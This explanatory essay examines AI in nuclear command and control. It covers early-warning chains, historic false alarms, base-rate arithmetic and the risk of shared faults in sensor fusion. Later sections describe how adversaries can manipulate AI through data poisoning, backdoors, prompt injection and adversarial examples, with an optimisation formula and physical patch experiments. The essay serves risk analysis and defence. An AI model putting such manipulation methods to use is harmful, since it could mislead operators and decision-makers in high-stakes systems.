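# Manipulated and brittle AI in nuclear, chemical and space command

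## How nuclear command works and where AI enters it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons: planning for their use, watching for an attack, deciding whether to use them, and giving the order. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. A chain of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links carries warning of an attack to the president and the president's order to the crews. Armed forces have automated parts of this chain since the 1950s and are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that detect attacks, sort intelligence and propose options. This software can fail by itself, or an enemy can deceive it, and the mistake may then reach someone with only minutes to decide. The same worry applies to the command of satellites and to defence against chemical weapons. This section starts with the American nuclear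 system because it is by far the best documented.

People often confuse NC2 with NC3. NC2 is the authority. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, networks, procedures and people through which the president exercises it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, follows US doctrine and divides NC2 into five functions:

- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.
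- **Planning:** writing and changing the plans for using the weapons.
- **Situation monitoring:** collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events in the world.
- **Decision-making:** assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use the weapons.
- **Force direction:** carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop.

### From warning to order

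A Russian land-based missile takes a little under thirty minutes to reach the United States. Launch under attack means ordering retaliation after the warning but before the warheads land. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, says the United States deliberately keeps this option. The option explains why the whole system emphasizes speed.

In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, an infrared satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch, during a boost phase of four to seven minutes. The data goes at once to NORAD (the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack), US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which directs the nuclear forces) and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Software compares the signal with preset thresholds, and crews judge whether it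 is real.

Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. They provide the second confirmation required by dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm an attack. Reflected sunlight may fool an infrared camera, but it should not show up on radar. It is less clear how strictly the rule is applied. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026) suggests in *On the Precipice* that the present infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. For regional warning, STRATCOM accepts some possible false warnings in exchange for an earlier alert, according to the Nautilus Institute's (2026) summary of a redacted STRATCOM instruction.

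The next step is a series of conferences, which are scripted calls over secure lines. Participants in the first assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM join a missile attack conference to confirm the details and review the options. Participants in a final conference oversee the sending of the order. The president picks from prepared plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and proves his identity with codes on a card.

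An article in New Politics on the journalist Annie Jacobsen's account of a nuclear war puts the president's decision time at six minutes, a popular but unofficial figure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. If an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything before the launch process. But a missile that has just left its silo is still close to the explosions. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, so the decision has to come by about minute 23. Hays says that an intercontinental attack may give as little as 15 minutes' warning, which would move the deadline to about minute eight. Detection, confirmation and the conferences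 must all happen before the deadline. Nearly all of this pressure comes from the silos, because submarines at sea can survive a first strike and fire later.

Once the president decides to launch, the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM produce an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it over several radio and satellite paths at once. Very-low-frequency signals reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch, even if the alarm that prompted it proves false.

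None of this obliges a president to launch. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* cites Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of STRATCOM, for the view that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing": the missiles can launch within minutes of an order, but someone has to give it. The United States also deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first detonations, or only after the attack was over. (Hays uses "launch under attack" only for retaliation after the first detonations, but the term usually has a wider meaning.) This is a fair answer to the fear that the missiles could launch on their own, but a president who wants to keep the option of launching on warning still has no more than the half hour.

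Hays argues that well-designed AI software could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences with more people. He also warns that faster tools could do the opposite if they bypass the sensors that should confirm the first report and leave too little time for deliberation.

### Four kinds of software

"AI" covers programs with very different risks, and much of the argument about nuclear AI goes wrong at this point.

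Rule-based automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace an odd result back to the rule behind it, but the software does badly in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile early warning relies on such software to identify a launch and plot its course, and a human operator then validates the finding. American satellites were already picking missile plumes out of background clutter automatically in the 1970s. Rule-based software is best suited to situation monitoring, but it also serves force direction, where pre-programmed systems can compose the launch message once a person has decided to launch.

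Engineers train a classifier by giving it labelled examples, such as radar tracks or satellite images, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Nobody writes down the test it ends up applying, and if the program is a deep neural network, that test is hard to work out afterwards. Classifiers also suit situation monitoring, where they might separate warheads from decoys or a missile launcher from a lorry. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Related methods help with force management by predicting which equipment will break down.

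Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise reports, draft plans and answer questions, so their obvious uses are in planning and decision support. They also produce confident-sounding falsehoods, which researchers call confabulations or hallucinations. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that they were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models have improved since, but public benchmarks can't settle whether his judgment still holds, because the relevant test data is secret.

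An AI agent is a program, often built around a language model, that observes its surroundings, makes a plan, acts on it and keeps working towards a goal. In planning, an agent could revise strike plans as new intelligence arrives, and in force direction it could reroute messages around a jammed link. Hays sees a medium risk that such rerouting could accidentally cut part of the decision chain out of the call. Shanahan thinks armed forces will very probably adopt agents for operations and intelligence work. He worries most that it is much harder to enforce limits on what an agent does than to give it a task.

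The human's role matters as much as the type of program. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorises the action, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervisor stops it. STRATCOM promises a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing the president's decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that deference to the machine can turn a human in the loop into something like a human on the loop, even if the rules stay the same. In that case, the operator still authorises each action but no longer judges the information on the screen.

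### Brittleness and manipulation

A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply in unfamiliar ones, even when no adversary is interfering with it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The problem is particularly bad in nuclear warning because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, notes that developers must rely on synthetic data because they lack real cases of nuclear escalation. Synthetic data contains only the situations its designers thought of, so a model trained on it might mistake a natural phenomenon for a missile.

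Manipulation requires an attacker, who can corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), plant a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off (a backdoor), alter an input so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example), or place instructions in a document so that a language model reading it follows them (prompt injection).

Brittleness and manipulation can both put a wrong answer on a screen, but they should be treated as separate problems. Suppose a classifier errs once in a million images. If tomorrow's images resemble today's, a commander can plan around that rate. Against an opponent the rate means very little, since the opponent will look for the one image that fails and choose when to show it. More varied training data should make a system less brittle, but may do little to stop a determined attacker. Dual phenomenology, which checks one type of sensor against another,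 has a similar gap. Heat sensors and radars seldom make the same natural mistake, but if one program merges both feeds, an attacker who corrupts that program can defeat both checks. Participants in crisis exercises that Saltini describes seem to have recognized this, and asked for separate early-warning systems that would not depend on the same AI data.

### What states use in late 2026

Published accounts of the American position seem to conflict mostly because they use "AI" to mean different things. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 procedures. The Federation of American Scientists reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. If rule-based software counts as AI, then missile warning has used AI for half a century, and Shanahan must mean the newer, trained kind.

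Even on that reading, "no evidence" seems a little strong. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate about opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), which sounds like an intention to do so. NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and Mishra and Reiner list it among the uses of machine learning in early warning.

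Saltini and colleagues err in the other direction by calling it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but testing a model in a laboratory is very different from connecting it to a command post. In January 2026, Hays found no explicit American policy decision to place AI at the critical decision points of NC3.

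The two most recent accounts conflict less than they first appear to. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, which cared more about planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They did mention AI in NC3 cybersecurity. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. It listed intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment, and much of that lies around NC3 and not inside it. The United States therefore most likely has old automation in its warning system, some machine learning in data fusion and network defence, and newer models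 in the offices that supply intelligence and plans. Most of NC3 is secret, so this assessment could be wrong if it misses a classified programme.

The evidence on the other nuclear states is thinner and older. Saltini surveyed official and expert writing in November 2023 and found mostly interest in AI, with little confirmed use.

- **Russia:** Experts described AI as already at work in guarding sites and patrol routes and in support for day-to-day and combat decisions. Some saw a possible role in semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for retaliation if the leadership is dead.
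- **China:** Analysts saw value in early warning, intelligence and decision support, but thought the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions. Saltini and colleagues add that China has little Cold War hardware to replace and could therefore install new technology quickly.
- **France:** Official documents discussed AI for data analysis and for weighing courses of action, and said almost nothing about nuclear weapons. French officials worried more about other states' reliance on AI.
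- **United Kingdom:** Officials wanted AI for situational awareness and planning. They made no explicit link to the nuclear force beyond a commitment to human control.
- **India and Pakistan:** Public descriptions deal with structure more than software. Both states concentrate command near the political centre, which raises concern about single points of failure.

### The indirect route

Shanahan's most important point is that AI could shape a state's nuclear decision even if the state kept every trained model out of NC3 and had no secret programme.

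In a hypothetical conventional crisis, an image classifier like those the Pentagon's Project Maven uses on surveillance footage labels some vehicles in a forest as mobile missile launchers. An analyst short of time accepts the label. A language model condenses that analyst's report and forty others into a page, keeping the line about the launchers but dropping the doubt about the image. A planner reads the page and concludes that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces. Every nuclear system has worked as designed and a human has been in the loop throughout, but the president receives the finding as ordinary intelligence, unaware that a model had any part in it.

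Most NC3 systems support both conventional and nuclear missions. This overlap, which specialists call entanglement, makes crossings between the two easy. Hays notes that the hardened AEHF communications satellites, which the Pentagon certifies for nuclear orders, carry conventional traffic most of the time.

Presidents have always relied on reports from people they never met, and human analysts make mistakes too. Shanahan accepts that some of the effects of AI may not differ much from those of the years before it, but he worries that errors will compound. An error in one model becomes the input to another, and people under stress tend to trust the output. If several offices use the same model, their reports will appear to confirm one another when they share a mistake, and even a careful reader will overcount the independent sources.

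Shanahan gives no case in which an AI error has passed through assessments into a nuclear decision. But AI is already in use at the first stage of that process. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Shanahan wants governments to map where AI touches the information that nuclear decision-makers receive, and to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind a nuclear option. Disclosure would help if the label stayed attached, but he says the output of these tools can pass into broader assessments, and from there into nuclear planning, without attribution.

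## False alarms in missile warning

Nobody has shown that an AI error has reached a nuclear decision. But ordinary radars, satellites and computers have produced false warnings of missile attack since 1960, and the five best-known cases had different causes. In 1960 and 1983, a sensor registered something natural as missiles. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked, but a computer behind them displayed an attack that wasn't happening. In 1995, a radar correctly detected a rocket, but its crew didn't know what the rocket was for. Better AI would help with only some of these problems.

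### The moon and the sun

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, that had just entered service signalled a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the certainty attached to the signal at 99.9 percent. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar reported dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The radar's pulses had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway. An echo from the moon takes more than two seconds to return, far longer than one from any missile, but apparently nobody had designed the system to reject such echoes. In the usual telling, officers doubted the report partly because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

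The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983. UPI (2019) reports that Soviet satellites indicated several American Minuteman missiles were on their way, and that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, received one launch warning after another. The system eventually counted five missiles. The accepted explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor. Petrov reported a false alarm, and ground radars never detected a missile. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. This account comes mostly from interviews he gave years afterwards, so it may be tidier than his thinking that night. Still, he was using knowledge about how wars start, which the satellite's infrared sensor couldn't provide.

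### Attacks that no sensor saw

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded through the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400 missiles of all kinds. NORAD's staff understandably couldn't tell from the display alone that the alarm was false, since the scenario had been designed to look like an attack.

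The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Within about a minute, officers at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that this contradicted the warning. Brown wrote that they settled the matter in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

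Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that bomber crews manned their aircraft and Minuteman crews received preliminary warnings, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo.

The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that the test software crossed into the live display in a way NORAD never managed to reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test centre. In March 1980, before the centre opened, a simulated target appeared as a real one during trials of a new west-coast radar, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False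 Events* (1980). The radar was not yet in service, so the mistake went no further.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

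At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. Within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's screen next showed 2,020 land-based missiles, a display at the Pentagon then showed 200 missiles, and a later display showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The last conference call closed 32 minutes after the first false display. NORAD then installed a software fix, but three days later the fault came back, the fix failed to catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

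In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) list three signs of the error: no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no pattern expected of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD saw none of the false data because its own screens received data by another route, and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

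The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every stage. That seems right but incomplete. Brown was more worried and told Carter, "I consider the situation to be very serious." NORAD made three changes that did not require AI: it changed the filler message, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages.

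### A real rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew saw a large, fast-climbing rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Experts still disagree about how dangerous those minutes were.

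The Americans had made a milder version of this mistake in March 1980. Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training, and one missile's projected path seemed to include the United States. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at GAO judged the test-data and chip failures preventable but wrote of mistaken launch reports that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD's false events had not stopped.

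Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context. In 1995 the missing context was a notice that had been received but not passed on. A classifier given only radar tracks would have lacked it too.

### Learning from an attack that never happened

Missile warning systems compared new events with old ones long before modern neural networks. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites of 1980 compared a heat source's infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures, so engineers had to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the crews with false alarms. In 1979 this led to 1,544 routine conference calls, plus 78 to evaluate detections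 that might have threatened North America.

A trained classifier makes the same comparison with far more features, and it may separate a missile plume from a sunlit cloud much better than a hand-written rule can. Developers can train it on records of test launches, space launches and many harmless events, but they have only synthetic data for attacks.

That data reflects its designers' guesses. If developers also test the model on simulations from the same program, they check it against the same guesses, and a perfect score may only mean that the model has learned the simulator. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, points out that even if developers find or generate enough data, the model will still make mistakes because its method is statistical, and that in nuclear warning even a very rare mistake could be catastrophic.

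War is also a distribution shift. A missile test usually involves one missile or a few, launched from a known site in peacetime, with every sensor intact. A war would bring burning fuel depots, salvos of conventional missiles, jammed radars and perhaps damaged satellites, and aircraft and submarines would be in unusual places. The false-alarm rate that engineers measured in peacetime could therefore be badly wrong during the weeks when someone might act on an alarm.

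Saltini, in an essay for the European Leadership Network, imagines such a case. In 2029, during a war over Taiwan, an American detection model trained on synthetic data reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles that doesn't exist. The model has a perfect record on test launches, so the operators believe it and the United States retaliates. Some people later blame the false alarm on a submarine drill and odd atmospheric conditions. The story is invented, so it proves nothing about how likely this is, but it shows why a perfect record on test launches is weak evidence. Saltini notes that a model could also make the opposite error and mistake real missiles for a meteor.

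Human crews have never seen a nuclear attack either. They train on simulations, and people wrote the rules that failed to filter out the moon. But unlike an AI system, a person who sees something strange can ask whether it makes sense, as Petrov did.

### Confident error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that about 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. A standard classifier divides 100 percent among a fixed set of categories, with none for unfamiliar objects unless the designers add one. It can therefore assign an unfamiliar object to the missile category with a high score. Engineers can correct the scores on familiar data, but the correction may fail under a distribution shift.

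Older warning systems had this problem too, as with the 99.9 percent at Thule. Another example is from 3 October 1979. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported joining a conference call at four in the morning because a west-coast radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

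Engineers check a warning system's calibration by comparing its stated confidence with how events turned out. They can do this for thousands of harmless events but not for attacks, so nobody can say whether "99.9 percent certain of attack" is right 99.9 percent of the time or almost never.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if it is looking for something very rare. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how bad this gets. For alarms it comes down to a fraction:

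share of alarms that are real = (attacks per year × detection rate) ÷ (attacks per year × detection rate + false alarms per year)

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attack. Suppose we expect one real attack every 1,000 years, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks and produces one serious false alarm every ten years. Each year it would then produce an average of 0.00099 real alarms (0.001 × 0.99) and 0.1 false ones, so about 1 percent of alarms (0.00099 / 0.10099) would be real. The table keeps detection at 99 percent and changes the other two numbers.

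| Situation | Real attacks per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 9% |
| A hundred times fewer false alarms | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 50% |
| Grave crisis | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 50% |
| Grave crisis with ten times more false alarms | 0.1 | 1 | about 9% |

Even a tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be a great engineering success, would leave ten out of eleven alarms false. Perfect detection would barely help, because nearly all alarms are false. The crisis rows are the most worrying. If an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual, the same alarm is far more credible. But if the crisis also makes the sensors less reliable, much of that extra confidence is mistaken, and a commander has no way of knowing which row describes his situation.

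By the same arithmetic, a classifier can report a 99.9 percent chance of attack when the true chance is about 1.3 percent. Suppose developers train it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. A score of 99.9 percent then means that the sensor data are 999 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event. If there are 78 possibly threatening detections a year, as in 1979, and one attack every 1,000 years, the odds that any given detection is an attack start at about 1 to 78,000. Multiplying by 999 raises them to about 1 to 78, or a probability of about 1.3 percent.

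### Two sensors and one shared fault

Dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to agree, is supposed to solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in 1 percent of looks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once in 0.01 percent of looks (1 percent of 1 percent). Requiring both to agree therefore makes false alarms a hundred times rarer than with either sensor alone.

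Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared fault, such as a single AI model that processes both feeds. The shared fault makes both sensors wrong at once in 0.1 percent of looks. The remaining errors, 0.9 percent for each sensor, coincide by chance in about 0.008 percent of looks. The total is about 0.11 percent, roughly eleven times the figure for fully independent errors. Improving the sensors enough to halve their separate errors would only lower the total to about 0.10 percent, because nearly all of it comes from the shared fault.

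In 1980 a single faulty chip misled three command posts. It did little harm because the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to each post, bypassing NORAD's computers. The other radars reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by one of those radars, SAC could not check that radar directly, but it could see that the satellites had detected no launches. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers.

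An AI fusion model could remove much of this protection. Every command post would receive the same output, so the posts would agree even when the model was wrong. Because the model would be trained to recognize attacks, its false alarms would tend to look like real attacks, unlike a random scatter of 2s. Of the three clues from 1980, crews would be left with only the sensors showing no missiles, and only if designers kept the raw feeds on the screen.

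### The case for AI in early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning have good answers to some of these concerns. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Tamburrini quotes, recommended using AI for early warning and sensor fusion to "validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections." It wanted people to keep making the decision to use nuclear weapons.

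A good classifier ought to reduce misreadings like those of 1960 and 1983, since the moon, for example, doesn't move like a missile. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. She adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Checking for broken sensors would have helped less than it might seem in 1979 and 1980, because the sensors were fine and the fault lay in the computers behind them. But a program that monitored the whole chain might have flagged that no satellite had detected the 2,020 reported missiles.

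A reasonable reply to the base-rate argument is that raising the chance that an alarm is real from 1 percent to 9 percent means cutting serious false alarms from one per decade to one per century. If a leader has a 1 percent chance of wrongly retaliating each time, accidental war falls from once in 1,000 years to once in 10,000. Fewer alarms also make crews less likely to dismiss a real one, which worried Brown in 1980. This is probably the best argument for AI in early warning, but its weak point is the assumption that the 1 percent chance of wrongful retaliation stays constant. If leaders trust a system more because it rarely gives false alarms, and that chance rises to 10 percent, accidental war becomes as likely as before.

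*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and argues that it could also reduce nuclear accidents and give leaders more time to decide. Tamburrini replies that people would have to check the software's answer, which could use up the time saved.

Whether software helps missile-warning crews depends on the job it does. If it clears harmless detections, which were the great majority in 1979, crews can give more attention to the few that matter. If it announces attacks, crews have to check its warnings when they have little time. Wrongly clearing a real attack would also be terrible, but a country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate, whereas it could not take back a launch ordered because of a false alarm.

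Horowitz and colleagues did not think neural networks were mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control, and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt them slowly. The expectation of slow adoption is starting to look dated. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

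### What would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about things the Pentagon could measure. It could run a trained classifier on live data beside the present system for several years, without acting on its output, and count how many detections each would have passed to a threat conference. If the classifier passed far fewer and still caught every known test launch, the optimists would have real evidence. Such a trial couldn't prove a very low failure rate, but it would be better evidence than a vendor's statement of what the software is meant to do.

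Engineers could also test for brittleness by leaving every example of one kind of event, such as a falling rocket body, out of the training data and then showing the model one. A model that flagged the object as unfamiliar would be much safer than one that reported a missile with high confidence. A separate team should build the simulated attacks used for testing, so that the people who train the model don't also write its tests.

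The key measure for fusion is how often the channels fail together. Testers could plant faults in the fusion program during exercises and record whether crews with access to the raw feeds caught them, and how many minutes it took. If the crews caught nearly all of them quickly, shared faults would be much less of a concern. Otherwise, the program would be weakening dual phenomenology, even if it was accurate on ordinary days.

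It would be much harder to find out how a president would treat an alarm from a system that had not been wrong for twenty years. Exercises can provide only limited evidence, because participants know the missiles aren't real.

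## Deceiving AI systems and the people who rely on them

Nobody meant to cause the false alarms of the Cold War. In 1980 officers caught the faulty chip's error partly because its numbers made no sense. Someone who set out to deceive a warning system would pick a more convincing error and a worse moment. Many writers on nuclear risk worry that AI makes this kind of deception easier. Their argument goes roughly like this:

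1. An adversary can deceive the AI systems that armed forces use.
2. The output of those systems shapes decisions about weapons that could kill millions.
3. In a crisis, leaders have little time to check that output.
4. So an adversary could cause a catastrophe by deceiving an AI system.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems. They warn that leaders who overlook this may rely on the systems too heavily in a crisis. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that faster military decisions leave less time to de-escalate over a hotline, but concede that AI could lower the risk if it proved more reliable or rational than people.

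The premises don't quite establish even the modest conclusion that a catastrophe could happen. Adversaries can deceive some AI systems, and some AI systems shape grave decisions, but the conclusion follows only if some of these are the same systems. Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from commercial models and public research, while the second premise is about systems that outsiders can't test.

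The second and third premises are also in tension, because the software that is easiest to deceive is mostly used where people have the most time to check it. Leaders have only minutes to respond to a missile warning, but the software behind that warning is mostly old and rule-based. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Trained models are used more in intelligence and planning, and Shanahan notes that in some crises leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

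This is less comforting because the slow decisions affect the fast ones. Manipulated intelligence could change how a leader interprets an alarm even if the warning system itself is untouched. In the illustrative arithmetic for missile warning, an alarm had a 1 percent chance of being real in normal times and a 50 percent chance in a grave crisis. A deceiver could spend a week convincing a leader that there is a grave crisis. If an ordinary false alarm then occurred, the leader would think it about fifty times more likely to be real than it was. The deceiver would need luck, because at one serious false alarm per decade, the chance of one in any given week is only about 0.2 percent.

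### The corrupted adviser

The possibility of an enemy corrupting an AI adviser came up at three workshops that RAND, an American research organization, held in May and June 2017. Between 15 and 19 people attended each, mostly from AI and nuclear security. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, sort expert opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought that an AI able to upset the nuclear balance would be too hard to build. "Alarmists" thought such an AI might be possible but wanted AI kept out of nuclear war entirely. "Subversionists" concentrated on how an adversary could trick an AI.

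Geist and Lohn considered a system that would advise leaders on escalation without any connection to the launchers. They thought that at least part of this was feasible by 2040, and that a proven adviser could make war less likely by reducing human error. But many of the experts worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) argues that the faster American tools collect and process intelligence, the more an enemy gains by feeding them falsehoods.

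These were expert opinions, not experiments, and the experts disagreed about whether subverting AI would increase or reduce the danger. At the second workshop, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find and track a state's hidden missile launchers. Another group, which included a prominent expert on networks that learn to make realistic fakes, replied that states could use the same kind of technique to hide their launchers from the AI. That would protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Some weaknesses in military AI, such as one in a program that hunts for submarines, may therefore help keep the peace.

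### Images that a model misreads

An attacker who uses an adversarial example doesn't need to break into anything. The model stays exactly as its engineers left it, and the attacker changes only what the sensor sees. To find the right change, the attacker solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change to the image. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change so that a person is unlikely to notice it. The attacker adjusts the image to make the loss large without altering the model, whereas engineers training the model adjust it to make the loss small on a fixed set of images.

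Tamburrini describes classifiers that mistook a school bus for an ostrich and a model turtle for a rifle after changes that people could hardly see. He explains that a classifier may identify a cat by patterns scattered across the pixels, while a person looks for whiskers and a tail. He also describes a physical test in which researchers used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to alter the light on a stop sign. An AI system then classified it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

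Overhead imagery is closer to military use. In 2022 Andrew Du and colleagues optimized patterns against a program that finds cars in aerial images, printed them, and placed them on or near real cars. The patterns made the program much worse at finding the cars. However, the camera was far closer than any satellite, and the researchers noted that distance, weather and lighting make such attacks harder. The evidence for radar is weaker because most published attacks on radar-image classifiers alter a recorded or simulated image inside a computer. These attacks show that the classifier is fragile, but not that objects on the ground could produce the same effect.

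Missile warning systems would be even harder to fool. A printed pattern can't hide the heat of a rocket engine, and an attacker has little fine control over how a plume looks from orbit. Tamburrini argues that these experiments pave the way for attacks on AI early warning. He may be right in the long run, but a stop sign is easier to attack in almost every respect.

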